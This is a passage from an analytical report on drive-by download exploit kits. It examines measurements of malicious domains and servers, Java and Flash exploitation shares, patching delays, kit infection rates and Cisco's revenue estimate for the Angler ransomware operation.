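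Researchers could also find other malicious pages by searching outward from the ones they knew. *Detecting Malicious Landing Pages in Malware Distribution Networks* (2013) describes rules for predicting which pages led to known malware networks. Tests confirmed 57% of the predicted pages, and these enlarged the known networks by 17%. Nappa and his co-authors similarly started with two public lists of malicious addresses and regularly checked which servers the listed domains pointed to. They found 69 servers that never appeared on the lists and 30 others before the lists included them, together about a fifth of the 488 servers in the study.

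### Pages, domains and servers

One attack could involve thousands of hacked pages, hundreds of sites and a single server, so the count depends heavily on whether it measures pages, sites or servers. The table compares Google's results for 2007 with a dataset that Grier and colleagues assembled in the spring of 2012. An initial domain is the site a victim set out to visit, and a final domain is the one that served the exploit or malware.

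| Unit | Provos and Monrose, 2007 | Grier and colleagues, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious URLs a victim might open | 3,417,590 | 77,353 |
| Initial sites or domains | 181,699 | 16,302 |
| Final sites or domains | 9,340 | 6,309 |

The count of malicious URLs was 98% lower in 2012 than in 2007, and the count of final domains was about a third lower. Neither difference is a sound measure of how attacks changed, because the 2012 researchers did not list every malicious page Google knew. They started from about 5,000 malicious programs that Google had collected over roughly two months, and counted the URLs that led to them. They also used a second collection of malware from two kits, which may account for some of the final domains.

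Links between domains make counting harder still. More than 46% of the final domains received victims from more than one initial URL, and 43% of the initial domains sent victims to more than one final domain. Treating each pair of initial and final domains as a separate attack would count many attacks several times.

The share of drive-by attacks attributed to exploit kits also depends on whether one counts URLs or initial domains. In their summary, Grier and colleagues credit nine kits with 92% of the malicious URLs. Their detailed analysis gives the same 92% for ten groups of URLs, and the tenth group appears to be URLs that ended in a bare program file and showed no sign of a kit. The nine kits, two of which the team could not name, accounted for just over 47% of initial domains, and the bare program files accounted for 49%. The team could not tell whether a kit had helped deliver those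 files, so the kits' share of initial domains was between about 47% and 96%. The 92% figure is no reason to prefer the top of that range, because it appears to include the bare program files.

Blackhole had the largest share, with 28% of the initial domains and 29% of the final ones. Incognito, another kit, had 10% and 13%. These shares are minimums. If all the bare program files had come from kits, in the same proportions as the rest, Blackhole's share of initial domains would have been about 57%.

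### How long the attacks stayed up

The final domains had a median life of 2.5 hours, but a criminal operation could outlast them because one server could have many domains. When one domain stopped working, the server was often still reachable through another. Nappa and colleagues therefore identified servers by IP address. For 11 months from March 2012, they tried to download malware from each server about once an hour, and treated a server as offline after six failures in a row. The median server delivered malware for 16 hours, more than six times as long as the median domain lasted. About 60% stopped within a day, but 10% lasted more than a week and a few lasted up to two and a half months. The true lifetimes may have been longer, because a server could have been running before it appeared on a public list. The shortest-lived servers may also be missing, if they disappeared before anyone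 listed them.

To try to work out which servers belonged to the same criminals, the researchers then grouped servers that had shared a domain, a distinctive web address, a malware file or a malware file's icon. This produced 172 groups, of which 119 had only one server. The other groups had 6.2 servers on average and ran for a median of 5.5 days, usually with one or two servers active at a time. When one server went down, the operators replaced it with a copy.

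No list of real operations was available to check these groups against, but some of the results support them. The method put all 21 servers running the Phoenix kit in one group, although it did not use the type of kit. But it also seems to have split some operations. Two groups delivered Reveton, a program that locked computers behind a fake police notice, and they probably belonged to the same gang. Such splits make the estimated number of operations too high and their estimated lifetimes too short.

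Most of the initial domains, by contrast, were legitimate sites that criminals had hacked. Grier and colleagues report a median duration of 44 days for them, measured from the first to the last time anyone looked up the domain during the study, which covered at most 60 days. A hacked shop or newspaper has visitors before the attack and after the repair, so this figure does not measure how long a site stayed dangerous. The study period also limits each domain's duration to 60 days, even if the site had existed for ten years.

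Short-lived final domains also made blacklists less effective. Grier and colleagues found that only 22% of the final domains were on Google's Safe Browsing list, which browsers used to warn users about dangerous addresses. The listed domains had received traffic for a median of 17 hours before Google listed them and continued to receive it for another 11 hours. They lasted a median of two days, while most of the unlisted domains disappeared long before 17 hours had passed.

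Safe Browsing may still have protected people from the other 78%, because Google could list the hacked site or an intermediate page instead, and a browser that stopped there would never reach the final domain. The researchers thought initial pages were the better target for this reason. But the low share shows that a list of final domains would be a poor source for counting them.

Complaining to the company that hosted a server was also slow. From September 2012, Nappa and colleagues sent abuse reports about 19 servers that they had already watched for 24 hours. Each report included a recording of the server attacking one of their machines. Seven reports received a reply. Nappa and colleagues give the unanswered share as 61%, although 12 out of 19 is 63%. With so few reports, the true rate of unanswered reports could be from about 40% to 80%.

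The servers stayed up for an average of 4.3 days after a report: 3.0 days when someone replied and 5.1 days when nobody did. One provider disconnected the server at once. Another told the researchers to write to its customer and wait five days. The customer then demanded to know who the researchers really were, and the server came down only after more complaints.

The 4.3 days cannot be fairly compared with the median lifetime of 16 hours, because the researchers reported only servers that had already lasted a day, which excluded the 60% with shorter lifetimes. They also had no similar group of unreported servers for comparison, so the result cannot show whether reporting shortened any server's lifetime.

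### How many people reached the pages

Google's *Four years of web malware* (2011) reports that Google was showing about 3 million malware warnings a day to more than 400 million users. This is about 1.1 billion warnings a year, or one per user every 133 days. A warning shows that someone was about to open a page Google knew to be dangerous, but not whether they went on to open it, and one person could receive several warnings in a day. The count also leaves out people who opened dangerous pages Google had not yet found, and they were in greater danger.

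Popular sites could expose many people quickly. Virus Bulletin's *Researchers find many popular sites serving drive-by downloads* (2012) reports on a scan of the 25,000 most visited websites in February 2012. The scan found 58 sites (0.2%) that served drive-by downloads at some time that month. On an average day two did, or less than 0.01%. At two sites a day for 29 days, each of the 58 was dangerous for about one day on average.

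The researchers estimated that these sites had exposed more than 10 million users, or about 170,000 per site. They probably based this on the sites' normal traffic. If so, the estimate includes every visitor, even those the attackers filtered out.

Grier and colleagues came closer to measuring visits to the attacks themselves. Before a browser can open a site, it has to look up the domain's numerical address, usually by asking a server called a resolver that the user's internet provider runs. The team obtained records of these lookups from 135 points on the internet between March 1 and April 20, 2012, an average of 727 million a day.

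The records have gaps, because a resolver stores each answer for a period set by the domain's owner. If a second customer asks for the same domain during that period, the resolver uses the stored answer and nothing new appears in the records. To correct for this, the researchers assumed that lookups arrive at random at a steady average rate, λ, and estimated it for each resolver as

λ ≈ D / ΣΔT

where D is the number of recorded lookups and ΔT is the time between the expiry of one stored answer and the next recorded lookup. Suppose a resolver stores answers for 5 minutes, and the records show lookups at 0, 8, 15 and 24 minutes. The stored answers expired at 5, 13 and 20 minutes, so the waits were 3, 2 and 4 minutes. Three lookups in 9 minutes is one every 3 minutes, or about eight in the 24 minutes after the first. The records show only three.

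The median initial domain received an estimated 30 lookups a day in this sample, but the busiest 1% each received more than 22,548. Google's domain received 87,442. About 37% of random samples of 100 hacked domains would include none of the busiest 1%, and visitor estimates based on those samples would be far too low.

The researchers estimated that the final domains, which hosted the exploit pages, received only 47,250 lookups over 60 days, or about 790 a day. The busiest 1% of initial domains, about 163 sites, together received at least 3.7 million lookups a day, more than 4,000 times as many. Most people who visited a hacked site were evidently never sent to an exploit page. Attackers may have controlled only a few of the site's pages, or controlled them for only a few days, and filters turned some visitors away. The researchers also did not know every final domain that a hacked site had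 used, which may account for part of the difference.

Both numbers can count the same person more than once. Someone who returned to a site several times could cause several lookups, and a kit that attacked each address only once would still receive the repeat visits. The researchers therefore used their estimates to rank domains by popularity, not as exact totals.

Scaling up to the whole world would be even less reliable, because a single American home internet provider supplied 75.6% of the lookups, and people elsewhere may not have faced the same risk. A campaign aimed at Russia would hardly show up in these records. In 2007 Google found 64% of malicious initial sites in China and 16% in the United States, and an American provider's customers probably visited few of the Chinese ones.

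Infection rates from a kit's control panel cover only visitors who reached the kit, so an estimator should multiply them by lookups of final domains. Using lookups of hacked sites instead could overstate infections by a factor of thousands.

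## How much exploitation depended on Java, Flash and late patching

The infection rate depended on which programs a visitor's computer had and how old the installed versions were. Nearly every account of exploit kits mentions Java and Flash, usually with a percentage, but the percentages differ. For 2012, one security company put Java's share of exploitation at 50% and another at 87%, though both may be right because they counted different things.

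### Java's share in 2012 and 2013

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky collects reports from customers who agree to share data about the attacks its products block. Half of the exploit attacks that Kaspersky detected in 2012 targeted Java, and 28% targeted the PDF viewer Adobe Reader. For 2013, Kaspersky put Java's share at 90.52%.

Neither figure is a share of all web attacks. Kaspersky's products blocked 1.7 billion web attacks in 2013, 93% of them by recognising a malicious address, so nobody saw which program the attacker would have exploited. Kaspersky's *Java under attack* counted 14.1 million attacks with Java exploits in the 12 months to August 2013, less than 1% of a year's web attacks. The 90.52% describes only the attacks in which an exploit got far enough for Kaspersky to identify it. Kaspersky thought most of the blocked addresses led to exploits, and the mix behind them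 was probably similar because attackers were using the same kits.

The jump in Java's share from 50% to 90.52% also looks too large. Java attacks were 33.3% higher in the year to August 2013 than in the previous year. If they rose by about as much between the two calendar years, attacks on all other programs must have fallen by about 86%. Criminals did turn to Java, but such a steep fall suggests that Kaspersky also changed how it classified exploits or began stopping the others at an earlier stage.

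Kaspersky gives the number of users who encountered a Java exploit in its 12-month study as both 3.57 million and 3.75 million. The larger number matches the sum of two half-yearly counts, which would double-count anyone attacked in both halves. The study covered more than 40 million people with Java on their computers, so no more than about 9% of them encountered a Java exploit that Kaspersky's products recognised.

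Cisco, which sells network equipment and security products, reported a higher share for Java. Its *Java exploits account for 87% of total web exploits* gives the 2012 figure from the company's 2013 annual report. Part of the difference from Kaspersky's 50% may be because Cisco counted only web exploits, while criminals could also email PDF files that exploited Adobe Reader. Without Reader, Java's share in Kaspersky's data would have been 69%.

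*Java Primary Cause of 91 Percent of Attacks* (Kerner, 2014) reports Cisco's best-known figure, that Java accounted for 91% of indicators of compromise (signs that an attacker has broken into a system) in 2013. A Cisco researcher explained that a Java exploit was the last stage observed in these attacks. The data came from Sourcefire, a security company that Cisco bought in 2013, according to InternetNews' *Cisco Points the Finger at Java as the Leading Indicator of Compromise*.

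Kerner gives 91% as the figure for the whole of 2013. A later Cisco press release, carried by wallstreet-online as *Cisco Midyear Security Report Highlights Weak Links in Increasingly Dynamic Threat Landscape*, calls it a high point reached in November 2013 and puts the share at 93% in May 2014. If November was the peak, the average for 2013 was lower than 91%. eWeek's *Java No Longer Such a Big Risk, Cisco Security Report Finds* (2015) described the figure as 91% of all attacks. Cisco had not measured that, and applying the figure to all cyberattacks would greatly overstate the number that used Java.

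*Adobe & Java Make Windows Insecure* (2013), by the German testing laboratory AV-TEST, covers a longer period and gives a lower figure. It attributes 66% of the flaws that malware exploited on Windows to Reader, Flash and Java together, so Java's own share must have been smaller still. A long study would include years before Java became the main target.

### The move from Java to Flash

Java's share then fell quickly. Kaspersky measured it at 45% of blocked exploits in late 2014 and 13% in 2015, by which time all known kits had dropped their Java exploits. Microsoft (2016) found that Java applets made up almost half of the objects it detected on malicious pages in some quarters of 2014 and a negligible share by the end of 2015.

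Flash replaced Java in the kits, yet it accounted for only 4% of exploit attempts in Kaspersky's chart for 2015. Kaspersky's products often blocked an attack at the kit's landing page, before any Flash exploit arrived, and counted it under "browsers", which made up 62% of the total. According to Kaspersky, these pages most often served Flash exploits. Flash's real share was therefore between 4% and 66%, and probably well above 4%.

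Kaspersky's earlier figures for Flash are also uncertain. *2012 by the numbers* ranks Flash fourth that year with 2% and credits its automatic updates, but Kaspersky's full bulletin gives fourth place and the same 2% to Android. In 2013 Android was third with 2.5%, so Flash had at most 2.5% if Kaspersky counted it separately.

Trend Micro, a Japanese security company, found that exploit kits began using 17 more flaws in 2015, 13 of them in Flash. Kaspersky also listed 13 Flash flaws that common kits adopted that year.

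*Gone in a Flash* (2015), a report by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, ranked the flaws most often linked to exploit kits. Eight of the top ten were in Flash. The company studied what people had written on the web about more than 100 kits and did not analyse any malware, so a flaw could rank high because many people discussed it, even if kits infected few machines through it.

Recorded Future's next ranking covered 141 exploit kits from mid-November 2015 to mid-November 2016, and six of its top ten flaws were in Flash, according to Dark Reading's *Adobe Flash Flaws Dominate Exploit Kits In 2016* (2016). Dissent (2016) reposted the company's main findings in *New Kit, Same Player*, including that none of the previous year's ten flaws remained on the list. By 2017, Recorded Future found only three Flash flaws in the top ten, but that list also covered phishing campaigns, which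 may explain part of the fall.

| Period | What the figure counts | Java | Flash | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Exploit attacks detected | 50% | uncertain | Kaspersky |
| 2012 | Web exploits | 87% | not given | Cisco |
| 2013 | Exploit attempts blocked | 90.52% | at most 2.5% | Kaspersky |
| November 2013 | Indicators of compromise | 91% | not given | wallstreet-online |
| May 2014 | Indicators of compromise | 93% | not given | wallstreet-online |
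| Late 2014 | Exploits blocked | 45% | not given | Kaspersky |
| 2015 | Exploits blocked | 13% | 4%, without landing pages | Kaspersky |
| 2015 | Ten flaws most often linked to kits | not given | 8 of 10 | Recorded Future |
| 2016 | Ten flaws most often linked to kits | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Dark Reading |
| 2017 | Ten flaws most used in kits and phishing | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Recorded Future |

Attackers used Java less partly because it became harder to exploit from a web page. From January 2014, Java by default ran only applets with a digital signature, which identifies the publisher, and Microsoft tightened Internet Explorer's security later that year. The signature rule protected only people who installed the new version, which may be why Java still accounted for 93% of the indicators of compromise Cisco found in May.

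Criminals also had fewer new Java flaws to choose from. Cisco tracked 54 urgent ones in 2013 and 19 in 2014, according to its *Java on the Decline as Attack Vector*. Only one of the ten flaws that attackers exploited most in 2014 was in Java. This is consistent with the 93%, because a single flaw can account for most attacks and the two figures cover different parts of the year. Far fewer people were also using Java in the browser, as Schuh's figures for Chrome showed, while Flash still ran on a large share of computers and had a steady supply of new flaws.

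### A few flaws carried most attacks

Kaspersky's *Evaluating the threat level of software vulnerabilities* draws on scans of more than 11 million customers' Windows computers in every week of 2012. The scans found 806 different flaws, with an average of about 12 per user. Only 37 were on at least 10% of the computers in at least one week, but these accounted for over 70% of all the vulnerable software detected. Criminals routinely used eight of the 37 in widespread exploit kits. Five were in Java, two in Flash and one in Adobe Reader.

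The eight are about 1% of the flaws found. Kits may have used more of them, because Kaspersky checked only the 37 common ones and kits also carried exploits for rarer programs. But a kit author gained little from a flaw that was on few visitors' computers.

Attacks were just as concentrated on a few flaws. Researchers reported 161 new Java flaws in the year to August 2013, up from 51 the year before. Exploits for six flaws made up at least 47.95% of the Java attacks that Kaspersky recorded in that period, and exploits for nine flaws, some of them older, made up about 81%. Kaspersky could not match about 14% of the attacks to a particular flaw, which leaves only about 5% for all other known flaws.

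*Quantitative assessment of risk reduction with cybercrime black market monitoring*, by Allodi, Shim and Massacci of the University of Trento, used data on more than 90 attack tools to examine how far attacks would fall if everyone promptly patched the flaws that criminals traded. A rough version of that calculation can be done for Java with Kaspersky's numbers. If every user had patched the nine flaws, up to 81% of the recorded attacks would have failed, provided the attackers had not switched to other flaws.

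Attackers usually did switch to newer flaws. Kaspersky compared the successive exploits to a relay race, in which attacks on a new flaw rose as attacks on an older one declined. In October 2012, for example, a newly found Java flaw replaced one that had become public in August. Kits quickly adopted the new exploit because it worked on several versions of Java. The 81% is therefore an upper limit on what patching those nine flaws could have prevented. The actual reduction would have depended on how soon a replacement appeared and how many people it could infect.

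### Old flaws and zero-days

Most attacks used flaws that already had a patch. In August 2013, the most exploited Java flaw that Kaspersky could identify was CVE-2012-1723, which accounted for 20% of attacks. It had become public in June 2012, and Oracle had released a patch within days. In 2012 attackers were also still using a flaw in how Windows handled JPEG images, which Microsoft had fixed in 2004 (MS04-028).

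Over the 12 months, more than half of the Java attacks targeted flaws from 2012, and 13.61% targeted flaws from 2013. (A later passage in the same study attributes the 13.61% to 2012, apparently by mistake.) Among the attacks Kaspersky could identify, the zero-day share was well below 13.61%, because most attacks on the 2013 flaws came after Oracle had fixed them. Even if every attack on a 2013 flaw and every unidentified attack had been a zero-day, the total would have been only about 28%.

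Attackers could go on exploiting a zero-day flaw for months after it was patched. Attacks on CVE-2013-0422, the subject of the US government's alert in January 2013, kept rising until February, although Oracle had fixed it within days. They then fell and stayed at about 25,000 a month until August. Oracle issued an emergency patch for an earlier zero-day, CVE-2012-4681, on August 30, 2012. Attacks on it dipped in October but were rising again by late November.

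The number of zero-days differs greatly from the number of zero-day attacks. FireEye, a security company, discovered 11 zero-day attacks in 2013. Many more people probably encountered exploits for those flaws after the patches than before, because by then ordinary exploit kit customers had them too.

Trend Micro similarly found that 14 of the 17 flaws that exploit kits adopted in 2015 had a patch before criminals used them widely. The other three were zero-days. That is a much larger proportion than the one in 450 that Symantec found among all new flaws in 2010, so kit authors favoured zero-days when they could get them. Attackers found some of the 17 flaws by studying the patches that fixed them, so releasing a patch helped criminals attack everyone who had not yet installed it.

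In July 2015, the Angler exploit kit began using zero-day exploits leaked from Hacking Team earlier that month. Trend Micro's *Hazards Ahead* (2015) lists five flaws the leak revealed in Flash, Internet Explorer and Windows. Angler and Nuclear both added an exploit for one of the Flash flaws, CVE-2015-5119. The kit authors did not have to find the flaw or work out how to attack it, because the leak exposed Hacking Team's own work.

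Trend Micro estimated that at least a billion devices ran versions of Flash with the leaked flaws. Most owners of these exposed devices never opened a page that led to an exploit kit.

Attackers who wanted as many infections as possible could use old flaws as a cheap substitute for new ones because many people updated slowly. A zero-day's main advantage for a kit was that it could also attack people who had updated. In August 2013, 57.5% of Java users in Kaspersky's data did not have the newest version. If an old exploit worked on all of those users' machines, a zero-day would have reached at most 1.7 times as many people. The advantage was greater when patches spread faster or when an old exploit worked on only some outdated versions.

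### How slowly people updated

Kaspersky also measured how slowly its customers patched Java. In 2012, the share with at least one of the five Java flaws that criminals were using was lowest in February, at 34.5%, and reached 61.1% in October. One group of flaws affected 52.4% of customers at the end of February, two weeks after Oracle released the patch. In early June, 16 weeks after the release, 37.3% still had them. At that rate, the share would have taken about seven months to halve.

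These scans recorded what customers had installed, including copies of Java that they never used. Kaspersky therefore checked which versions people used that autumn. Oracle released updates for serious flaws on August 30 and its next updates on October 16. In those seven weeks, less than 30% of Java users moved to the fixed versions. Kaspersky's *Despite Java vulnerabilities, only 28% switch to safest version* gives 28.2% after six weeks. New versions of Chrome, Firefox and Opera each reached 30% of users within about a week of release.

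Browser users and Java users were largely the same people, so carelessness alone can't explain the difference. The updating process must explain much of it. Kaspersky declined to blame users and asked for a more automatic process. The comparison also suggests that Java's flaws would have mattered less if its patches had spread as quickly as a browser's.

Flash was not much better in this study. A 2010 version with a known flaw was on an average of 10.2% of computers throughout 2012, with almost no decline. The Adobe Reader flaw that kits used was present on 13.5% of computers, although Adobe had patched it immediately. The persistence of the old Flash version undermines the company's explanation that Flash received few attacks in 2012 because it updated automatically.

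Java users updated faster in the summer of 2013. About six weeks after Oracle released update 25 of Java 7, 42.5% of the 26.8 million Java users in Kaspersky's data had the newest version. Kaspersky suspected that heavy news coverage of Java flaws that spring had persuaded people to update. Attacks on Java fell 21.9% from May to June and kept falling through August. Faster updating may have caused this, but Kaspersky noted that cybercriminals are usually less active in summer.

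All of these people had installed an antivirus product and agreed to share their data, so they may not have been typical. They could have been more careful than average, in which case the public took longer to patch.

### Infection rates and the MalwareLab experiments

Allodi, Kotov and Massacci noted in *MalwareLab* that sellers usually advertised infection rates of around 15% to 25%, which is higher than the 9% to 14% shown in screenshots of Blackhole's control panel. Biasini's figure for Angler in 2015 was 40%, but only among visitors who received an exploit.

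Panels are weak evidence. The MalwareLab team did not rely on the panels of the kits it tested because kit developers had an interest in exaggerating their products' success. The screenshots that reached researchers probably came from sellers advertising a kit or operators with results worth showing. Customers could limit the exaggeration by comparing the panel with the number of infected machines that reported to their own servers.

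Allodi and colleagues tested how well real kits worked against computers they had set up. They collected 34 leaked kits and chose ten that still functioned, first seen between 2007 and 2011. They configured the computers as plausible home machines, using 247 versions of Firefox, Internet Explorer, Flash, Reader and Java released between 2005 and 2013. For each of seven overlapping two-year periods, they drew 30 random combinations of software from that period, and any program could be left out.

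They installed these combinations on virtual machines running different versions of Windows XP, Vista and 7. Each machine opened a kit's page and stayed on it for 60 seconds. The kits delivered a harmless program instead of malware, and the team counted an infection only when that program ran and reported back to their server. Before testing the next kit, the team restored the machine from the same saved copy and, when necessary, cleared the kits' records of previously attacked addresses.

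An earlier version of the experiment was meant to measure how an exploit's success varied with the contents of the browser's memory. The team expected such variation and prepared about 40 vulnerable set-ups for each operating system, but the experiment failed because every exploit either worked each time or never worked. The team concluded that kit developers had built their exploits to work whatever the state of the machine's memory. If so, a 10% infection rate means that about one visitor in ten had a suitable machine, and that those machines were reliably infected.

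In the main experiment, the kits were about equally successful against software from any period up to 2009, but much less successful against software from 2010 onward. Eleonore had the highest peak, infecting more than 100 machines with software from 2006 to 2008, about half of those tested. Its success fell to its lowest level within the next two years of software releases. Bleeding Life, released in 2010, did best against software from 2009 to 2011 and infected no machines with later software. Only Crimepack and Shaman's Dream infected machines with software from across 2005 to 2012, but both peaked lower than Eleonore.

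Six of the ten kits performed identically throughout. The researchers suspected that some were copies of others or that one developer had sold the same product under several names.

These rates do not apply directly to real visitors. The experiment gave every software version an equal chance of selection and every period equal weight, although few people in 2011 still had software from 2006. It omitted Google Chrome, and 21% of the Flash installations appeared to have failed, which could have lowered the results for kits that relied on Flash. The kits were also leaked copies that no longer received updates. But a high success rate against old machines, combined with a much lower one against recent machines, can produce the rates on the panels. In a hypothetical example, if a fifth of visitors had old software and a kit infected half of them and 2% of the others, the overall rate would be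 11.6%.

In Kaspersky's scans, the share of customers with one group of Java flaws fell from 52.4% to 37.3% between the end of February and early June 2012, about when Grier and colleagues were collecting their data. Blackhole's rate of 9% to 14% is roughly a sixth to a third of that, even though it had exploits for other programs too. Some visitors must have had Java installed but switched off in the browser, or antivirus software that stopped the attack. Blackhole may not have had exploits for all of those flaws, and some of its visitors were probably automated programs. The share of people with a vulnerable plugin is easier to find than an infection rate, but using it instead could overstate infections several times over.

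### Were the plugins unusually flawed?

Exploit kits may have relied on Java and Flash because the plugins were unusually easy to attack, in which case removing them would have cut infections a great deal. But any program installed on as many computers and updated as slowly might have worked just as well. If so, removing the plugins would have led the kits to move to the next popular program and infect about as many people.

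Popularity alone does not fit Kaspersky's 2012 data on exploit kits, though the company used it to explain the attacks on Java. Kaspersky said that Java could not be considered the most vulnerable platform and that criminals simply knew how many people used it. In its data, Flash had 11 widespread flaws and Java had five, and users were slow to update both. Yet kits routinely used all five Java flaws and only two of the Flash flaws. They did not routinely use any flaws in iTunes or QuickTime, which were also among the programs with the most widespread flaws.

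Java also attracted attackers because many of its exploits could avoid Windows' defences. Many exploits corrupt a program's memory, and Windows has defences against this, such as placing code at unpredictable addresses and refusing to run data as code. IBM explained that the more common Java exploits instead defeated the part of Java that restricts what an applet may do, so they did not need to corrupt memory. According to eWeek's *Java Attacks Surge in 2013*, a researcher at HP said that kits used this type of flaw by far the most because it let attackers avoid the operating system's protections. The MalwareLab team also found that Windows defences had no effect on such exploits.

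The danger came from running Java in the browser. In a 2013 alert about two Java flaws, Oracle said they did not affect Java on servers or in ordinary desktop programs. Attackers could exploit them only if someone with an affected version opened a malicious page in a browser. A flaw was much less useful in an exploit kit if a web page could not start the affected program, however many people had it installed.

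The later history of Flash is evidence that its popularity drew attackers. Researchers found 63 flaws in it in 2017, 57 of them critical, but Recorded Future found that criminals were moving to Microsoft products, and thought the main reason was that fewer people used Flash. Adobe's new defences had not been enough to keep attackers away. According to Threatpost, CVE-2015-7645 was one of the first Flash flaws that attackers used after Adobe introduced those defences. A Russian espionage group used it against foreign ministries, and Recorded Future's *New Kit, Same Player* found that seven kits had adopted it, more than had adopted any other flaw in the 2016 ranking.

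Kits had changed targets before. An early Kaspersky analysis, from when Phoenix and Eleonore led the market, found that flaws in Internet Explorer, PDF software and Java made up 66% of the kits' attack methods. Java then became the main target, followed by Flash, and in 2018 eight of the ten most exploited flaws were in Microsoft products. Kits always had something else to attack, which supports the popularity explanation. But the replacements for Flash seem to have been worse targets, since Recorded Future's *Microsoft Targeted by 8 of 10 Top Vulnerabilities in 2018* reported that criminals were developing fewer new kits each year. It attributed this to a shift toward targeted attacks and a shortage of zero-days, and noted that the Adobe flaws that kits had relied on were dwindling.

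This evidence suggests that a program needed many users to be worth attacking, and that slow updates kept it worth attacking for longer. Among such programs, kits tended to target those that a web page could start and an exploit could reliably take over. Java in the browser met all of these conditions in 2013, and Kaspersky's 90.52% for that year shows how strongly criminals preferred it. Removing Java would not necessarily have prevented 90.52% of infections, because some visitors also had an outdated Flash or Reader that the kits would have attacked instead.

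## Estimating what the infections earned and cost

The last factor in the estimate, L / I, is the average loss per infection, which depends mostly on the payload. In 2012 kits mainly installed programs that made money indirectly, so the value of one infection was hard to work out. By 2015 Angler mainly installed ransomware, which blocks a computer or its files until the owner pays. A ransom is a specific sum, so Cisco Talos could multiply it by an estimated number of victims to put Angler's revenue at $60 million a year.

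### What kits installed in 2012

Grier and colleagues ran more than 10,000 programs installed by drive-by downloads. They used Windows XP machines in a closed environment that sent the malware's traffic to imitation servers. Their software grouped programs that contacted the same domains, made the same changes to the system or opened similar windows. Analysts then worked out which family each group belonged to and how it made money. To measure each family's popularity, the team estimated visits to the domains that delivered it.

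The table adds up the shares of the 17 families they ranked.

| Payload | How it made money | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Droppers | Installing other criminals' malware for a fee | 51.0% |
| Data stealers | Taking bank passwords and other data to use or sell | 21.2% |
| Fake antivirus | Charging people to remove infections they did not have | 14.0% |
| Browser hijackers | Sending the victim's browser to sites that paid for traffic | 7.7% |
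| Adware and attack tools | Showing advertisements, or flooding websites with requests | 3.7% |

The dropper ZeroAccess accounted for the most visits, at 35%. Another dropper, Emit, had the most distinct files (12%, against 5% for ZeroAccess) but only 1.8% of visits. The number of files mainly reflects how often criminals repacked their malware.

These infections are hard to value, partly because a dropper let several criminals profit from the same computer. A stolen bank password was worth something only if the account held money and the thief could get it out.

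The 17 families, none of which was ransomware, accounted for 97.6% of visits. Ransomware was therefore the direct payload in at most 2.4% of visits, although droppers could have installed it later. In July 2015, by contrast, Biasini found ransomware in about 62% of Angler infections.

Ransomware could make money from almost any computer because victims paid to get their own files back, so criminals did not need a victim with a bank account worth robbing or a buyer for stolen data. Collecting the money also became simpler. According to Good (2016), in *FBI Cyber Division Responses to Senator Wyden's Questions on Ransomware*, criminals switched to taking ransoms only in Bitcoin, a digital currency, after the authorities disrupted the CryptoLocker ransomware in May 2014.

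By the summer of 2015, victims without a backup also had fewer ways to recover their files. In April, Cisco had released a free tool that could decrypt files locked by TeslaCrypt, because the malware sometimes left its key on the victim's computer. The criminals fixed this flaw in July with TeslaCrypt 2.0, one of the two kinds of ransomware that Biasini saw Angler deliver that month.

### Cisco's calculation for Angler

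Biasini's estimate starts from the log of one Angler proxy server. The proxy was active for 13 hours, which he treated as a day, the average life of an Angler server. He then multiplied the number of visitors by a series of rates.

| Step | Rate applied | Result for one server |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses that received any Angler page | counted | about 90,000 |
| Addresses that received an exploit | counted | about 9,000 |
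| Infected computers | 40% | 3,600 |
| Infected with ransomware | 62% | 2,232 |
| Victims who paid | 2.9% | about 65 |
| Revenue | $300 each | $19,419 |

Biasini's lower count for a month was 147 proxies. At $19,419 each, that comes to about $2.85 million a month, or $34.3 million a year, which he rounded down to $30 million. He believed this operator ran up to half of all Angler activity, so he doubled the rounded figure to $60 million. Doubling the unrounded figure would have given $68.5 million.

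The figure of up to 90,000 victims a day that the report's summary gives for the operator is the traffic of one server. Later in the text, Biasini multiplies it by 147 servers to get more than 13 million addresses a month, so the whole operation would have reached about 440,000 a day. Cisco repeated the smaller number in an infographic, which credits the company with stopping the exploitation of 90,000 victims a day through nearly 150 proxy servers. If 90,000 a day had been the total for all the servers, the same method would give about $7 million a year instead of $34 million.

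The 40% success rate applies only to visitors who received an exploit, a tenth of those in the log. Among all 90,000 visitors, 3,600 were infected, or 4%. But Biasini's conclusion gives "close to 40%" as the share of users reaching Angler's servers who were infected. Applying that rate to all 90,000 visitors would overstate both infections and revenue tenfold.

The 40% also can't be compared directly with the 9% to 14% on Blackhole's control panels, because it is unclear which browsers the Blackhole figure covers. Angler looks about three or four times as effective if that figure covers only browsers that received an exploit, but less than half as effective if it covers every browser that reached the kit. The 10% of browsers that passed Angler's filter also depended on who its operators bought or stole traffic from, so the overall infection rate of 4% could change a great deal even if the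 exploits stayed the same.

### Which inputs Cisco measured

Biasini counted the 90,000 and the 9,000 in one server's log. Two thirds of the 90,000 addresses appeared in a single peak hour, so traffic came in bursts. One log can't show how much traffic varied between servers, and another server might have received a small fraction as much or several times as much. The number of IP addresses can also differ from the number of people, since a whole office can share one address and a home connection's address can change.

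The number of servers is also uncertain, since Biasini's higher count was 280. The 40% came from earlier Talos research, which he does not describe. His 62% is an average over all the Angler infections Talos observed, but as far as he could see, servers at the two hosting companies that carried most of Angler's traffic delivered only ransomware. One of the two was Limestone Networks, where he found this operator's servers.

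If this operator installed only ransomware, its revenue would rise to about $55 million. The total for the whole kit would still be $68.5 million, not double the operator's revenue, because keeping the average at 62% means the other half of Angler would have installed ransomware only about 24% of the time.

Cisco took its 2.9% payment rate from elsewhere, and Biasini credits it to the US government's computer emergency team, by way of Symantec. The figure apparently comes from a November 2012 Symantec study of a single family of malware that locked people's PCs. The Next Web's *Cybercriminals could make some $394K a month with malware that demands ransom* (2012) reports that the malware demanded $200 and that Symantec saw 68,000 infected addresses contact the gang's server in about a month. G5 Cyber Security's brief summary, *Ransom malware gangs making huge profits, Symantec discovers*,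 links the 2.9% to those 68,000 victims.

SecurityWeek (2012) also reported that the gang earned about $394,000 that month, which almost exactly equals 68,000 × 2.9% × $200. Symantec therefore probably calculated the earnings from the payment rate, so they do not confirm that rate. Three years later, the rate might have been higher because CryptoWall and TeslaCrypt encrypted people's files, which removing the malware did not restore. It might also have been lower because the ransom had gone up and more people had heard that they should keep backups.

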